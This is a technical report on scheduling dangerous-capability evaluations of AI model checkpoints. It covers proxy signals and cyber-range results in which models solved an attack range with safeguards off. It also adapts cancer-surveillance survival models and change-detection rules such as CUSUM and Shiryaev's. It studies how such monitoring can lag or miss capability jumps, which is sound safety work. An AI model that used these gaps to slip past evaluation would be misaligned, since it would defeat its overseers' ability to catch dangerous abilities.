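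For an attack with 32 independent steps, the formula gives:

| Success rate per step | Probability of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 98% | 52% |
| 99% | 72% |

For a safety team, the steep curve is real, because the harm comes from the complete attack. But the success rate per step rises earlier and more smoothly, so it could serve as a proxy signal. Real steps, though, aren't independent or equally hard. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. An average over all the steps may hide a single obstacle, and once a model can pass it, the model may soon complete the remaining steps.

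Scoring doesn't explain every case. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until training loss fell below a certain value. This was true even with smooth measures, so partial credit would have given no warning on those tasks.

### Looking for an ability before it appears

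Fine-tuning can provide a signal when small models' scores stay flat at chance level. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took small models that could only guess at a task and trained them further on examples of it. With fine-tuning, the ability appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would. They varied the amount of fine-tuning data and fitted a curve that predicts when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models with up to four times the training compute would have the ability.

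Of the candidates, this method comes closest to having a measured lead time. At the growth rates in Anthropic's example, a fourfold rise takes about four to eight months. But Snell and colleagues tested the method on four ordinary language benchmarks, including school mathematics and general knowledge. A safety team would need many worked examples of the dangerous task, and fine-tuning on them would make the model better at that task. The method is therefore better suited to cybersecurity challenges in a sealed environment than to pathogen design.

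Measures of a model's internal activity could in principle reveal an ability even earlier. The best demonstration is in a toy model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a tiny network to do modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The network first memorised its training examples, and its accuracy on new ones shot up only much later. The mechanism for doing the sum had been forming gradually before that jump. To see this, however, the researchers first had to work out the whole mechanism by studying a trained network. A developer would need to know what the mechanism for a dangerous ability looks like before any model has it. There seems to be no published figure for how accurately internal measures predict a dangerous capability in a large model.

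### The hardest cyber range

AISI's results from December 2026 show how steep a rise can be. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts as 11 of 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

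With 11 successes in 11 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. If Sol had, for illustration, ten attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 26%. Even with these cautious estimates, the rate rose by about 50 percentage points between two models that OpenAI rated less than two months apart.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". His staff had years of data from narrow tasks and earlier ranges, which suggests that such data may not give a precise forecast.

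#### Whether cheaper tests rose too

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes it possible to check this, because the company gave the same cyber tests to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The tests were atomic challenges, which are short tasks; CyScenarioBench, which consists of multi-stage attacks; and FrontierCyber, which uses real software and devices with no planted flaws.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
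|---|---|---|
| Atomic challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Atomic challenges: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber | 15% (34 of 226) | 38% (86 of 226) |
| Zero Energy | 0% | 100% of completed runs |

The short tasks would have made a poor trigger. Scores on two of the three groups had little room left to rise, and scores on the third hardly moved. Scores on the longer tests rose clearly. A score is most sensitive to improvement when the model succeeds about half the time. Doubling the odds of success raises a score of 94% by only 3 points, but a score of 27% by more than 15. So a developer should keep replacing its cheap tests with harder ones, so that current models always fail a good share of them.

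Choosing the right difficulty in advance is hard. Irregular had sorted the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but Sol solved 14% of the easy ones, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones. GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. The easy challenges were therefore the most sensitive to the jump between these two models, though nothing in Sol's results suggested they would be.

Scores on some cheaper tests rose along with the dangerous ability, but these results don't show that any rose beforehand, because Irregular compared the same two models. Sol's 27% on CyScenarioBench looks like a warning in hindsight, but at the time nobody could have known from that score whether complete attacks were one model away or four models away.

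The test results also conflict on how capable GPT-6 Astra had become. Irregular found that it could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges. OpenAI defines the Critical threshold partly as the ability to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets, given only a general goal. AISI thinks Zero Energy supports the Critical rating. "Hardened" evidently covers a range of difficulty, which makes the Critical threshold unclear, and any proxy signal for that threshold will be at least as unclear.

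Cybersecurity may have less need for a proxy. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the Zero Energy range is $168 per run, so ten runs cost about $1,700. Once an institute has spent five months building such a range, a developer could afford to run it on every major checkpoint, provided it can contain the model safely. Cheap signals would be more useful in biology, but far fewer figures have been published there.

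### The candidates compared

On this evidence, the strongest candidate is partial credit on a moderately difficult version of the dangerous task, perhaps with a general index as a second signal. Evaluators could also occasionally fine-tune an earlier model to predict further ahead. A blank cell in the table means a limited search found no figure, so somebody may have measured it.

| Signal | Cost | Accuracy | Lead time |
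|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss and effective compute | Almost none | Predictable trend in 39% of cases | |
| Small question sets (PACE) | About 1/100 of an equally accurate sample of agentic tasks | Average error of 3.8 points; 84% of pairs in the right order | None: same checkpoint |
| Capability index | | | Extending the trend was 7 months late for Mythos Preview |
| Narrow cyber tasks | About $15 a task (Opus 4.6) | Rose by 1 to 15 points when Zero Energy went from 0% to 100% | Up to a year, in one case |
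| Partial credit on a cyber range | About $85 a run (Opus 4.6) | | Halfway two months before the first complete attack, in one case |
| Fine-tuning an earlier model | | Accurate in some cases, on four ordinary benchmarks | Up to a fourfold rise in compute |
| Internal activity | | | |

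## How would a joint model for checkpoints be written?

A joint model for checkpoints would keep the medical model's two linked regressions. One would track the score on a cheap test from week to week, and the other would use the underlying score to estimate the hazard of crossing the capability threshold. The modeller first has to decide what corresponds to the patient, what counts as time, which event to predict, and which features of the score affect the hazard.

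### The unit, the clock and the event

The unit in PRIAS is a man, and the natural counterpart is a model lineage. Single training runs would give more units, but a run often starts from an earlier checkpoint and inherits its abilities, so runs can't be treated as independent the way patients can. A lineage can also cross a threshold in cybersecurity long before it crosses one in biology, so the most workable unit is a lineage paired with one capability domain.

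Pairs from the same lineage are related because better general reasoning helps in both domains. *Extended Joint Models for Longitudinal and Time-to-Event Data* (Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos, 2026), a guide to fitting such models, describes two kinds of term that could account for this. One is random effects that correlate across signals. The other is a frailty, a random term that raises or lowers a unit's hazard for reasons the signals don't explain. All the domains of one lineage could share a frailty.

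The clock could run in calendar time, training steps or the logarithm of effective compute. Training steps make sense only within one run, since a step of learning to predict text has little in common with a step of reinforcement learning. Effective compute has a better claim, because a fourfold rise means roughly the same thing whether it takes four months or eight. The two remaining clocks convert easily:

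$$\text{hazard per week} = \text{hazard per doubling} \times \text{doublings per week}.$$

In Anthropic's example of ninefold growth a year, effective compute doubles 3.2 times a year, so a hazard of 1% a week equals about 16% per doubling. If growth speeds up to 81-fold a year, the same hazard per doubling becomes 2% a week. A model in calendar time would keep the estimate near 1% until there were enough new crossings to correct it. But a model that measures time in compute doublings has a different problem, because doublings stop when training stops, while better prompts and tools can still extend what the AI model can do. A reasonable compromise is to measure time in weeks and include recent growth in effective compute as a covariate in the hazard.

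The event is the crossing of one threshold, and the joint model treats it as permanent. *Optimizing Active Surveillance for Prostate Cancer Using Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Denton and Morgan, 2021) makes the same assumption about cancer, which in its model can only move from low to high risk. The assumption is less likely to hold for AI, since a developer may follow a large AI model with a smaller, weaker one. The modeller could treat the smaller one as the start of a new lineage. If a developer has two thresholds, such as OpenAI's High and Critical, the modeller needs either two joint models or a multistate model with a separate hazard for each step.

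A lineage may also have crossed before anyone first tests it. *A Bayesian prevalence-incidence mixture model for screening outcomes with misclassification* (Klausch, Lissenberg-Witte and Coupé, 2024) addresses this problem in 810 people who had regular colonoscopies because bowel cancer ran in their families. The first examination found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 20.4% of them, and it may have missed others. An analysis that ignores the missed adenomas will later count them as new cases and overestimate how fast the disease develops. The model therefore includes a probability that disease was already present at time zero. In PRIAS, Li and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of men already had higher-risk cancer at diagnosis. A joint model for checkpoints needs a similar starting risk, especially when a developer writes a new test for an AI model already in use.

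### Equations for a weekly series

Suppose that the developer saves one checkpoint a week and gives it a moderately difficult version of the dangerous task, with partial credit. In week $j$, lineage $i$ completes $y_{ij}$ of $n_{ij}$ items. The signal model is then

$$y_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{ij}, \pi_{ij}), \qquad \log\frac{\pi_{ij}}{1-\pi_{ij}} = m_{ij},$$

$$m_{ij} = \beta_0 + b_{0i} + (\beta_1 + b_{1i})\,j + (\beta_2 + b_{2i})\,G_{ij}.$$

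$\pi_{ij}$ is the true success rate and $m_{ij}$ is its log odds, while $\beta$ and $b$ have the same roles as in the PSA model. $G_{ij}$ counts the major training stages that the lineage has completed by week $j$, so the curve can jump up when a stage ends. If the items are steps in one long attack, successes will cluster, and the model needs an extra variance term.

Log odds are a better scale than percentages for scores near the top of the range, since a rise from 90% to 95% is nearly four times as large in log odds as one from 50% to 55%. Miranda-Afonso and Rizopoulos warn that a coefficient with a constant effect on one scale does not have a constant effect on the other.

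They list several features of the curve that could enter the hazard: its current level, its current slope, its change over a fixed window, and its average over a window. The level is the obvious choice for checkpoints, since the threshold is itself a level of capability. The slope might give earlier warning, but it is hard to estimate. Yang and colleagues used the change in PSA over the previous year, and found that a one-unit rise multiplied the hazard of progression by 18.5, with a 95% credible interval from 5.7 to 60. That was with 833 patients. When they added the share of biopsy samples containing cancer, the estimate fell to 5.2. With a few dozen lineages, a slope term would mostly measure noise, so the first version of a checkpoint model should use the level alone:

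$$h_{ij} = h_0 \exp(\alpha z_{ij} + \gamma x_{ij}).$$

In this equation $z_{ij}$ is the level $m_{ij}$ in standard deviations from the average, and $x_{ij}$ is the recent growth in effective compute, relative to its usual rate. If the last negative evaluation was in week $L$ and was reliable, the cumulative risk in week $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = 1 - \exp\left(-\sum_{k=L+1}^{j} h_{ik}\right),$$

averaged over the uncertainty in the parameters, as in the medical model.

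A joint model for checkpoints can use a discrete-time hazard, which has one value per checkpoint instead of a continuous curve. This suits AI better because a lineage's capability can change at distinct moments, such as the end of a training stage or the release of a new tool. Suppose a developer finishes a major stage every 20 weeks, with a hazard of 10% in that week and 0.5% in each of the others, for an average of about 1% a week. If a stage ends four weeks after a negative evaluation, the cumulative risk rises to about 11% that week, and with a threshold κ of 10%, the next evaluation is due. A constant hazard with the same average would delay that evaluation until week 11.

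### A running example

The following example leaves out the compute term and uses invented numbers. A developer saves one checkpoint a week. The hazard is 1% a week at the average signal and doubles for each standard deviation above it, so $h = 0.01 \times 2^z$, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations above average. The risk threshold κ is 10%. If the signal stays constant after a perfectly reliable negative evaluation, the next one is due after $-\ln(0.9)/h$ weeks.

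| Signal | Hazard | Evaluation due after |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations above average | 4% a week | 2.6 weeks |
| One above | 2% a week | 5.3 weeks |
| Average | 1% a week | 10.5 weeks |
| One below | 0.5% a week | 21 weeks |

With weekly checkpoints, the developer would act in the first whole week after each of these times.

A hazard of 1% a week means a 41% chance of crossing within a year, whereas Li and colleagues estimated that 8.4% of men in PRIAS progress each year. The invented signal is also somewhat stronger than PSA velocity. If velocities in PRIAS follow a normal distribution, the 1.94-fold difference in hazard between the quartiles is about 1.6-fold per standard deviation.

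### Too few crossings

Tomer and colleagues had data on 866 progressions, whereas an AI developer might have a few dozen related lineages and a handful of crossings. The precision of a hazard model depends mainly on the number of events. With $d$ crossings at known times, the standard error of $\alpha$ is roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$. If the true effect were a doubling of the hazard per standard deviation of the score, the 95% interval would run from 1.9-fold to 2.1-fold with 866 crossings. With five, it would run from 0.8-fold to 4.8-fold, and the developer could not tell whether a higher score means a higher risk.

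The baseline hazard would be equally uncertain. With five crossings, if the estimate were 1% a week, the true hazard could plausibly be from 0.4% to 2.4%, so the wait at the average signal could be from 4 to 25 weeks. The real uncertainty would be larger, because lineages that share methods and hardware are not independent.

The model therefore has to be small. In their 2018 paper, Tomer and colleagues modelled the baseline hazard with a flexible spline of 15 to 20 knots. A checkpoint model could instead use a constant baseline hazard or a Weibull one, which has one more parameter and lets the hazard rise or fall steadily. Klausch and colleagues consider a constant hazard too restrictive for many cancer screening programmes. It may be too restrictive for AI as well, but five crossings are too few to estimate a more complicated shape.

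AI developers have one advantage over hospitals because they can test old checkpoints, whereas a hospital can't biopsy a prostate as it was last year. If the evaluation was negative in week 10 and positive in week 20, testing the week 15 checkpoint halves the interval. If the tests are reliable, at most four extra tests, including that one, find the week of the crossing. Retesting makes each crossing more informative but doesn't increase the number of crossings.

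#### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates each group's value from its own data and the other groups' data, giving the other groups more weight when the group has little data of its own. *A Bayesian approach to sharing information on sensitivity* (2025) applies it to a test that looks for many kinds of cancer at once. Its simplest model shares information about the test's sensitivity across all cancer types at a given stage. Other models exclude cancers that seem different, such as bladder, kidney and thyroid cancers, from the sharing, or use the data to help set how much each type shares.

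For AI, the groups could be capability domains. Suppose, for illustration, that the average hazard across domains is 1% a week, and that biology has had one crossing in 200 lineage-weeks, or 0.5% a week. One crossing is weak evidence, so if the domains' log hazards typically differ from the average by 0.5, the biology data get a weight of only 20%, and the pooled estimate is 0.87% a week. This is sensible if biology resembles the other domains, but otherwise pooling moves the estimate towards the wrong value, and a developer with three or four domains has too few to tell which is the case.

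#### Expert priors

A prior turns expert judgement into a number that data can later correct. If experts see a 50% chance of a crossing within a year, that corresponds to a constant hazard of 1.3% a week. The modeller must also decide how much weight to give this forecast. If it counts as two crossings in 150 lineage-weeks, another 150 lineage-weeks without a crossing halve the estimated hazard, and the wait at κ = 10% grows from 8 weeks to 16. If it counts as ten crossings in 750 lineage-weeks, the same evidence lowers the hazard only to 1.1%. With so little data, the schedule depends heavily on the experts' confidence, which is harder to check than their forecast.

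Klausch and colleagues also use weaker priors, which keep the coefficients from taking extreme values when there are few events, without favouring any particular answer. A checkpoint model would need these for at least $\alpha$ and $\gamma$.

#### Easier thresholds

Models have already crossed many lower thresholds, such as completing an expert-level narrow cyber task or the 32-step range that AISI uses. A developer could fit the same hazard model to those crossings. A hundred crossings, if independent, would narrow the interval for an effect that doubles the hazard to between 1.6-fold and 2.4-fold. They would also show how noisy the score is and how much it usually rises after a training stage.

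Easier thresholds are probably the best source of data, since actual models have crossed them. But this data can't supply the baseline hazard for the dangerous threshold, which depends on how much harder that threshold is. As AISI found with Zero Energy, years of results from easier tests may not reveal this. Easier thresholds also can't show whether a predicted risk of 10% is accurate. Twenty evaluations at that risk should produce two positives on average, but if the true risk were 20%, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing two or fewer.

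### Negative results that leave some risk

As with biopsies, the clock does not return to zero after a negative result from an imperfect test. If the evaluation has sensitivity $q$, the risk beforehand was $R$ and false positives are negligible, the remaining risk is

$$R^+ = \frac{(1-q)R}{1-qR}.$$

With a sensitivity of 80% and a prior risk of 10%, this is 2.2%. At a constant hazard $h$, the wait between evaluations becomes

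$$w = \frac{-\ln(1-q\kappa)}{h}.$$

In the running example, at the average signal, the results are as follows.

| Sensitivity | Risk after a negative result | Wait until the next evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10.5 weeks |
| 95% | 0.6% | 10.0 weeks |
| 80% | 2.2% | 8.3 weeks |
| 50% | 5.3% | 5.1 weeks |

These figures assume that misses are independent. At the other extreme, evaluators would always find the same 80% of crossings and never the other 20%. A second evaluation straight after the first would then leave the risk at 2.2%, instead of cutting it to 0.4% as it would if misses were independent. Missed crossings would also accumulate, so with a 1% chance of crossing each week, the risk just after an evaluation would be about 12% after a year of negative results, already above κ. Repeating the same evaluation could not lower the risk, so the developer would need a different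 one.

Imperfect tests also affect how the model learns from past crossings. Klausch and colleagues give every earlier interval a weight that shrinks by a factor of $1-q$ for each test that must have missed the event. If a lineage has its first positive result at its $K$th test, and the tests took place at times $v_1, \dots, v_K$ after a start at $v_0$ when it had certainly not crossed, its contribution to the likelihood is

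$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q(1-q)^{K-k}\,\{S(v_{k-1}) - S(v_k)\},$$

where $S(v)$ is the probability of not having crossed by time $v$. Take evaluations in weeks 10, 20 and 30, of which only the last is positive, with a sensitivity of 80% and a hazard of 1% a week. There is then a 21% chance that the crossing came before week 20 and that at least one evaluation missed it.

Sensitivity is hard to estimate. A run of negative results could mean that crossings are rare or that the tests often miss them, and the results alone aren't enough to tell which. Klausch and colleagues found that their model needed an informative prior on sensitivity to give stable estimates. *Semiparametric Analysis of Interval-Censored Data Subject to Inaccurate Diagnoses* (2026) treats both sensitivity and specificity (the share of negative cases that the test correctly clears) as known from earlier studies. No such studies exist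 for AI. The nearest substitute would be to retest old checkpoints with newer elicitation techniques and count how many earlier negatives turn positive, though this would still overlook any capability that the newer techniques miss.

False positives matter less for deciding when to run the next evaluation than for deciding how to respond to a positive result. At a prior risk of 10%, lowering specificity from 100% to 95% would raise the risk after a negative result only from 2.2% to 2.3%, but a positive result would then mean only a 64% chance of a real crossing.

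### Simpler alternatives

A landmark model is fitted at a chosen moment to only the cases that have not yet had the event, and uses their signals up to that moment to predict events over a fixed period afterwards. Ferrer, Putter and Proust-Lima (2017), in *Individual dynamic predictions using landmarking and joint modelling*, describe a naive version that uses the last reading and a two-stage version that first smooths the readings with a mixed-effects model. *Dynamic Predictions with Time-Dependent Covariates in Survival Analysis* (2013) notes that landmarking needs only a standard survival regression, whereas joint models need special software. Putter and van Houwelingen (2021), in *Landmarking 2.0*, summarise simulations in which landmarking was less efficient than a correct joint model, but could do better when the joint model had the wrong average curve. This makes landmarking attractive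 for AI, where nobody knows the right curve.

To use a landmark model, a developer must know which lineages have not crossed at the chosen moment. The latest such moment is the last negative evaluation, and only if that evaluation was reliable. A standard landmark model would therefore ignore every cheap test since then, even though the trigger depends on those readings.

Logistic regression avoids this problem. Each confirmatory evaluation becomes one row of data, with its result as the outcome and the recent signal and the time since the last negative as predictors. A close relative, complementary log-log regression, matches the running example exactly when the signal is constant and the tests are reliable:

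$$\log\{-\log(1-P)\} = \log w + \log h_0 + \alpha z,$$

where $P$ is the probability of a positive result after $w$ weeks. It has only two unknowns, $h_0$ and $\alpha$. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Prediction of Latent Health States* uses a similar method for biopsies, a logistic regression with one row per patient and year, which gives the same survival estimates as a standard hazard model when events fall in discrete, conditionally independent intervals. The main cost is that the regression treats the signal as exact, so noise in the score weakens the estimated effect.

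*Estimating optimal tailored active surveillance strategy under interval censoring* (2024) estimates a rule for when to test from pairs of successive negative and positive biopsies, without modeling the hazard. Such a method needs many pairs, and a developer with five crossings has at most five pairs.

In a joint model, a high score raises the hazard of a crossing, whereas in a hidden Markov model the crossing comes first and changes the scores that follow. Li and colleagues use a hidden Markov model that sorts PSA into three bands, each with one probability in low-risk men and another in high-risk men. They update the risk by adjusting it for the latest results and then adding the chance of a new progression. For checkpoints, suppose that the risk is 6% and the latest score is twice as likely after a crossing as before one. The risk then rises to 11.3% at once, whereas in a joint model a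 higher hazard raises the risk only over time. The hidden Markov model may describe AI better, since a new capability should show up in the scores. But the developer has to know how a lineage scores after crossing, and it has hardly any examples.

A partially observable Markov decision process uses the same hidden states and adds a plan for future tests. Li and colleagues needed more than 24 hours to solve one version exactly, so they developed fast approximations. Zhang, Denton and Morgan (2022) describe personalised strategies of this kind as challenging to implement. Li and colleagues also solved the model with estimates from four surveillance programmes and divided the possible risks into three regions: biopsy always recommended, biopsy never recommended, and a middle region for the doctor and patient to discuss. A developer with little data could usefully do the same with several plausible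 sets of priors.

For now, the two-parameter regression, with informative priors and a correction for sensitivity, is the most defensible starting point. A full joint model becomes worth building once the developer has enough crossings of easier thresholds to estimate how the noisy score relates to the hazard.

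## How long would the trigger take to notice a capability jump?

The delay depends mostly on whether the cheap signal shows the jump. In the running example, which has weekly checkpoints and a κ of 10%, a large jump in the signal would prompt a confirmatory evaluation after one to six weeks, depending on the statistical model. If the signal does not change, the wait averages about five weeks, or more than ten if the readings have been reassuring. The evaluation then takes about another month. These figures are illustrative calculations, since there seem to be no published measurements of the delay on real checkpoints.

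### The four parts of the delay

Four things have to happen between a crossing and its discovery:

1. The developer takes the next cheap reading. With weekly checkpoints, this takes half a week on average.
2. The estimated risk passes κ.
3. Evaluators arrange and run the confirmatory evaluation. Judging by Anthropic and OpenAI, this takes about a month.
4. If the evaluation misses the crossing, evaluators repeat it. With a sensitivity of 80% and independent misses, this adds a quarter of the interval between evaluations on average.

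The delays that Tomer and colleagues reported for prostate cancer cover only the first two parts, because their simulated biopsies were immediate and always accurate. The wait for the next blood test averaged between six weeks and three months, and the minimum gap between biopsies could add to that, however fast a man's PSA rose. The simulated PSA levels also followed smooth curves, so the median delay of 0.7 years doesn't show how the model would respond to a sudden jump.

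### A jump that the signal shows

A joint model reacts slowly to a jump because it smooths the readings. This is easiest to see in a model with only a random intercept, which gives each lineage one constant level. Suppose the levels have mean 0 and variance 1 across lineages, and the error in each reading also has variance 1. The estimated level after $n$ readings is then the sum of the readings divided by $n+1$.

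If a lineage has ten readings at 0 and then jumps to 3, the estimate after $k$ readings at the new level is

$$\hat m = \frac{3k}{11+k}.$$

The estimate is 0.25 after one reading at 3 and 0.8 after four, and it takes 11 readings to get halfway to the true level of 3. In the running example, the hazard doubles with each standard deviation, so the first reading after the jump raises the modelled hazard 1.2-fold, while the true level implies an eightfold rise. A longer record makes the estimate respond even more slowly. With 50 earlier readings at 0 instead of ten, the first reading at 3 would move it only to 0.06.

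The heavy-tailed errors in the PSA model would slow the trigger further, because the first reading after a real jump looks like a spike from an infection. With t-distributed errors of the same scale and three degrees of freedom, the most probable level would be about 0.07 after one reading at 3 and 0.3 after four such readings.

More flexible curves react faster. If the model lets the level drift from week to week with a standard deviation of 0.5, the estimate reaches 1.2 after one reading and 2.6 after four. But the model also reacts to noise, so a stray reading two standard deviations too high would raise the hazard 1.7-fold.

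Splines give the PSA model some of this flexibility, but its curve bends most easily early in surveillance because two of the three internal knots fall in the first year. A checkpoint model would need knots throughout, since nobody knows when a jump will come. A velocity term would also help, because the slope is very steep during a jump, but only if there were enough lineages to estimate the term's effect.

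### Quickest change detection

Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, deals with this problem. Readings follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after the change without too many false alarms. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace the field to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when a single measurement fell outside fixed limits, much like a raw-signal trigger. E. S. Page improved on this by adding up the evidence from successive measurements, a method now called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

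The evidence in a reading is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the reading is after the change and before it. Suppose that the errors are normal and that the change raises the average by $\delta$ standard deviations. If $x_n$ is the latest reading, in standard deviations from the old average, the CUSUM statistic is

$$W_n = \max\left\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \delta x_n - \frac{\delta^2}{2}\right\}, \qquad W_0 = 0.$$

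Before the change, the added term averages $-\delta^2/2$, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. After the change, it averages $+\delta^2/2$ and the sum climbs. The alarm goes off when $W_n$ reaches a threshold. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ ensures that false alarms are at least $\gamma$ readings apart on average, and the delay is then roughly

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{\delta^2/2}.$$

| Jump | Approximate delay with one false alarm per 100 readings |
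|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 9.2 readings |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3 readings |
| 3 standard deviations | 1.0 reading |

CUSUM is faster than the random-intercept model because it resets to zero whenever the evidence points to no change, so fifty weeks without a jump don't reduce the weight of the first reading after one. Gary Lorden showed that no method has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM when false alarms are very rare, and George Moustakides later proved that this holds at any false alarm rate.

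The formula for the delay is only approximate unless false alarms are very rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a related rule for a jump of one standard deviation, with a 0.56% probability of a false alarm. The average delay was 13.9 readings, while the equivalent simple formula gives about 10. Even the best methods take a long time to detect very small changes. In another of their examples, a shift of 0.1 standard deviations took about 500 readings to detect, which would be nearly ten years of weekly checkpoints.

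A false alarm here means an unnecessary confirmatory evaluation. One per 100 weekly readings is about one every two years, so a developer could tolerate more. But the delay grows only with the logarithm of $\gamma$, so accepting five times as many false alarms would shorten the delay for a jump of one standard deviation from 9.2 readings to 6.0.

#### Shiryaev's rule

The related rule in that simulation is due to Albert Shiryaev, and it comes closer to a cumulative-risk trigger because it calculates a probability. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the change has happened by reading $n$, and $\rho$ the chance that it happens between one reading and the next. The rule first adds the new risk and then adjusts for the likelihood ratio $L$ of the latest reading:

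$$\tilde p = p_n + (1-p_n)\rho, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{\tilde p L}{\tilde p L + 1 - \tilde p}.$$

This is the same kind of update as in a two-state hidden Markov model. In the running example, $\rho$ is about 1% a week. If a jump of three standard deviations follows a negative evaluation, a single reading at the new level has a likelihood ratio of 90 and raises the risk from 1% to 48%, well above κ. In the random-intercept model, the same reading leaves the risk at 1.2%.

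The next table shows the week in which each method would order another confirmatory evaluation if the jump came just after a negative one. The weeks are calculated as if every reading equaled the signal's true level and Shiryaev's rule used the correct jump size.

| Method | Jump of 1 standard deviation | Jump of 3 standard deviations | Jump that does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | Week 11 | Week 11 | Week 11 |
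| Joint model, random intercept | Week 8 | Week 6 | Week 11 |
| Joint model, drifting level | Week 6 | Week 3 | Week 11 |
| Joint model that knows the true signal level | Week 6 | Week 2 | Week 11 |
| Shiryaev's rule | Week 4 | Week 1 | No test |

Smoothing only partly explains why the joint model is slower. Even with the exact signal level, the joint model would add the extra risk week by week, whereas Shiryaev's rule and the hidden Markov model raise the risk at once.

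Assuming a small jump is safer when its size is uncertain. A CUSUM set for a jump of one standard deviation would detect a jump of three in about 1.8 readings, compared with 1.0 for a CUSUM set for three. But the CUSUM set for three would usually miss a jump of one, because its sum would still tend to fall after the change.

#### Better readings

The delay is inversely proportional to the square of $\delta$, so reducing the noise in the signal often shortens the delay more than changing the alarm rule does. Running the cheap test four times on each checkpoint halves the random error and doubles $\delta$. For a jump of one standard deviation, this cuts the delay from about nine weeks to just over two, with the same total number of runs.

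*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) found something similar on a much smaller scale. It applies change detection to a language model's output to find where the model starts making things up. Scoring each token separately with a better classifier was enough to cut the detection delay to 18 tokens. Accumulating evidence across tokens accounted for only about a quarter of the total improvement over a simple baseline. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes change-detection alarms for monitoring deployed models, where prompts, users and model updates can all shift the data.

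### Limiting the number of expensive observations

The classical theory assumes that taking readings uses no resources. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) adds a limit on the average number of observations before the change. One of its motivating cases is a cheap battery-powered sensor that can switch on more sophisticated and costly ones.

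Their method adds a second threshold to Shiryaev's rule. The observer takes a reading only when the probability of a change is at least $B$, and declares a change when it exceeds a higher threshold, $A$. Without readings, the probability rises through the prior risk alone:

$$p_{n+1} = p_n + (1-p_n)\rho.$$

At 1% a week, the probability takes six weeks to climb from zero to a $B$ of 5%. The observer then takes readings until the probability falls below $B$ again or exceeds $A$. A very reassuring reading lowers the probability further, so the next pause is longer.

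In simulations with a jump of one standard deviation, the method used up to 25% fewer observations before the change, with almost no extra delay in detecting it. With a 10% longer delay, it could use up to 70% fewer. When changes were rare, it also did much better than skipping observations at random. A 2012 sequel, *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, considers the worst case instead of assuming a known probability of change.

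For an AI developer, the expensive observation is the confirmatory evaluation, and κ corresponds to $B$. The method suggests that evaluators can shorten the fourth part of the delay by testing again immediately when a doubtful negative leaves the risk above κ, instead of waiting another full interval.

Lubenia and Banerjee (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design*, come closer still to the combination of a proxy signal and a confirmatory evaluation. At each step, the observer can use either a strong, costly test or a weak, cheap one. The method keeps a running sum like CUSUM's, but lets it go below zero:

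- The observer starts with the strong test and continues with it while the sum is zero or higher.
- When the sum falls below zero, the observer switches to the weak test. The further it has fallen, the longer this phase tends to last.
- The strong test resumes when the sum climbs back above zero, or after a set number of weak readings.

The worst-case average delay is within a constant of the delay the observer would get by always using the strong test. This assumes that each test gives its result within one time step, but a confirmatory evaluation takes about four weeks, during which a developer may save four more checkpoints.

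The later paper *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Efficient Experiment Design and Unknown Post-Change Model* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2026) handles changes of unknown size by designing for the one that is hardest to detect. Its example is an intruder alarm with a microphone and a worn-out camera. In the worst case, an intruder on the video is almost indistinguishable from background clutter, so the microphone counts as the better sensor even if the camera sometimes gives a clearer signal. By the same reasoning, a developer should judge a proxy signal by the smallest change it might show when a lineage crosses the threshold.

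Both papers assume that every test responds to the change at least a little. If the cheap test doesn't respond at all, only the limit on its consecutive readings can be relied on to bring back the strong test.

### A jump that the signal does not show

A lineage can cross a threshold while its cheap scores stay flat, for example because the new ability depends on a skill the cheap test does not cover. In that case, only accumulated risk can prompt an evaluation. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe the same limit for Shiryaev's rule. When the readings carry almost no information, the likelihood ratio stays close to 1, and the time of the alarm depends on the prior alone.

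A crossing is about equally likely at any point in the interval between two evaluations, so the average wait is about half the interval. At the average signal in the running example, evaluations are 10.5 weeks apart and the average wait is about 5 weeks. If the signal is one standard deviation below average, the interval is 21 weeks and the average wait is over 10 weeks. With a fixed eight-week schedule, the average wait would be 4 weeks.

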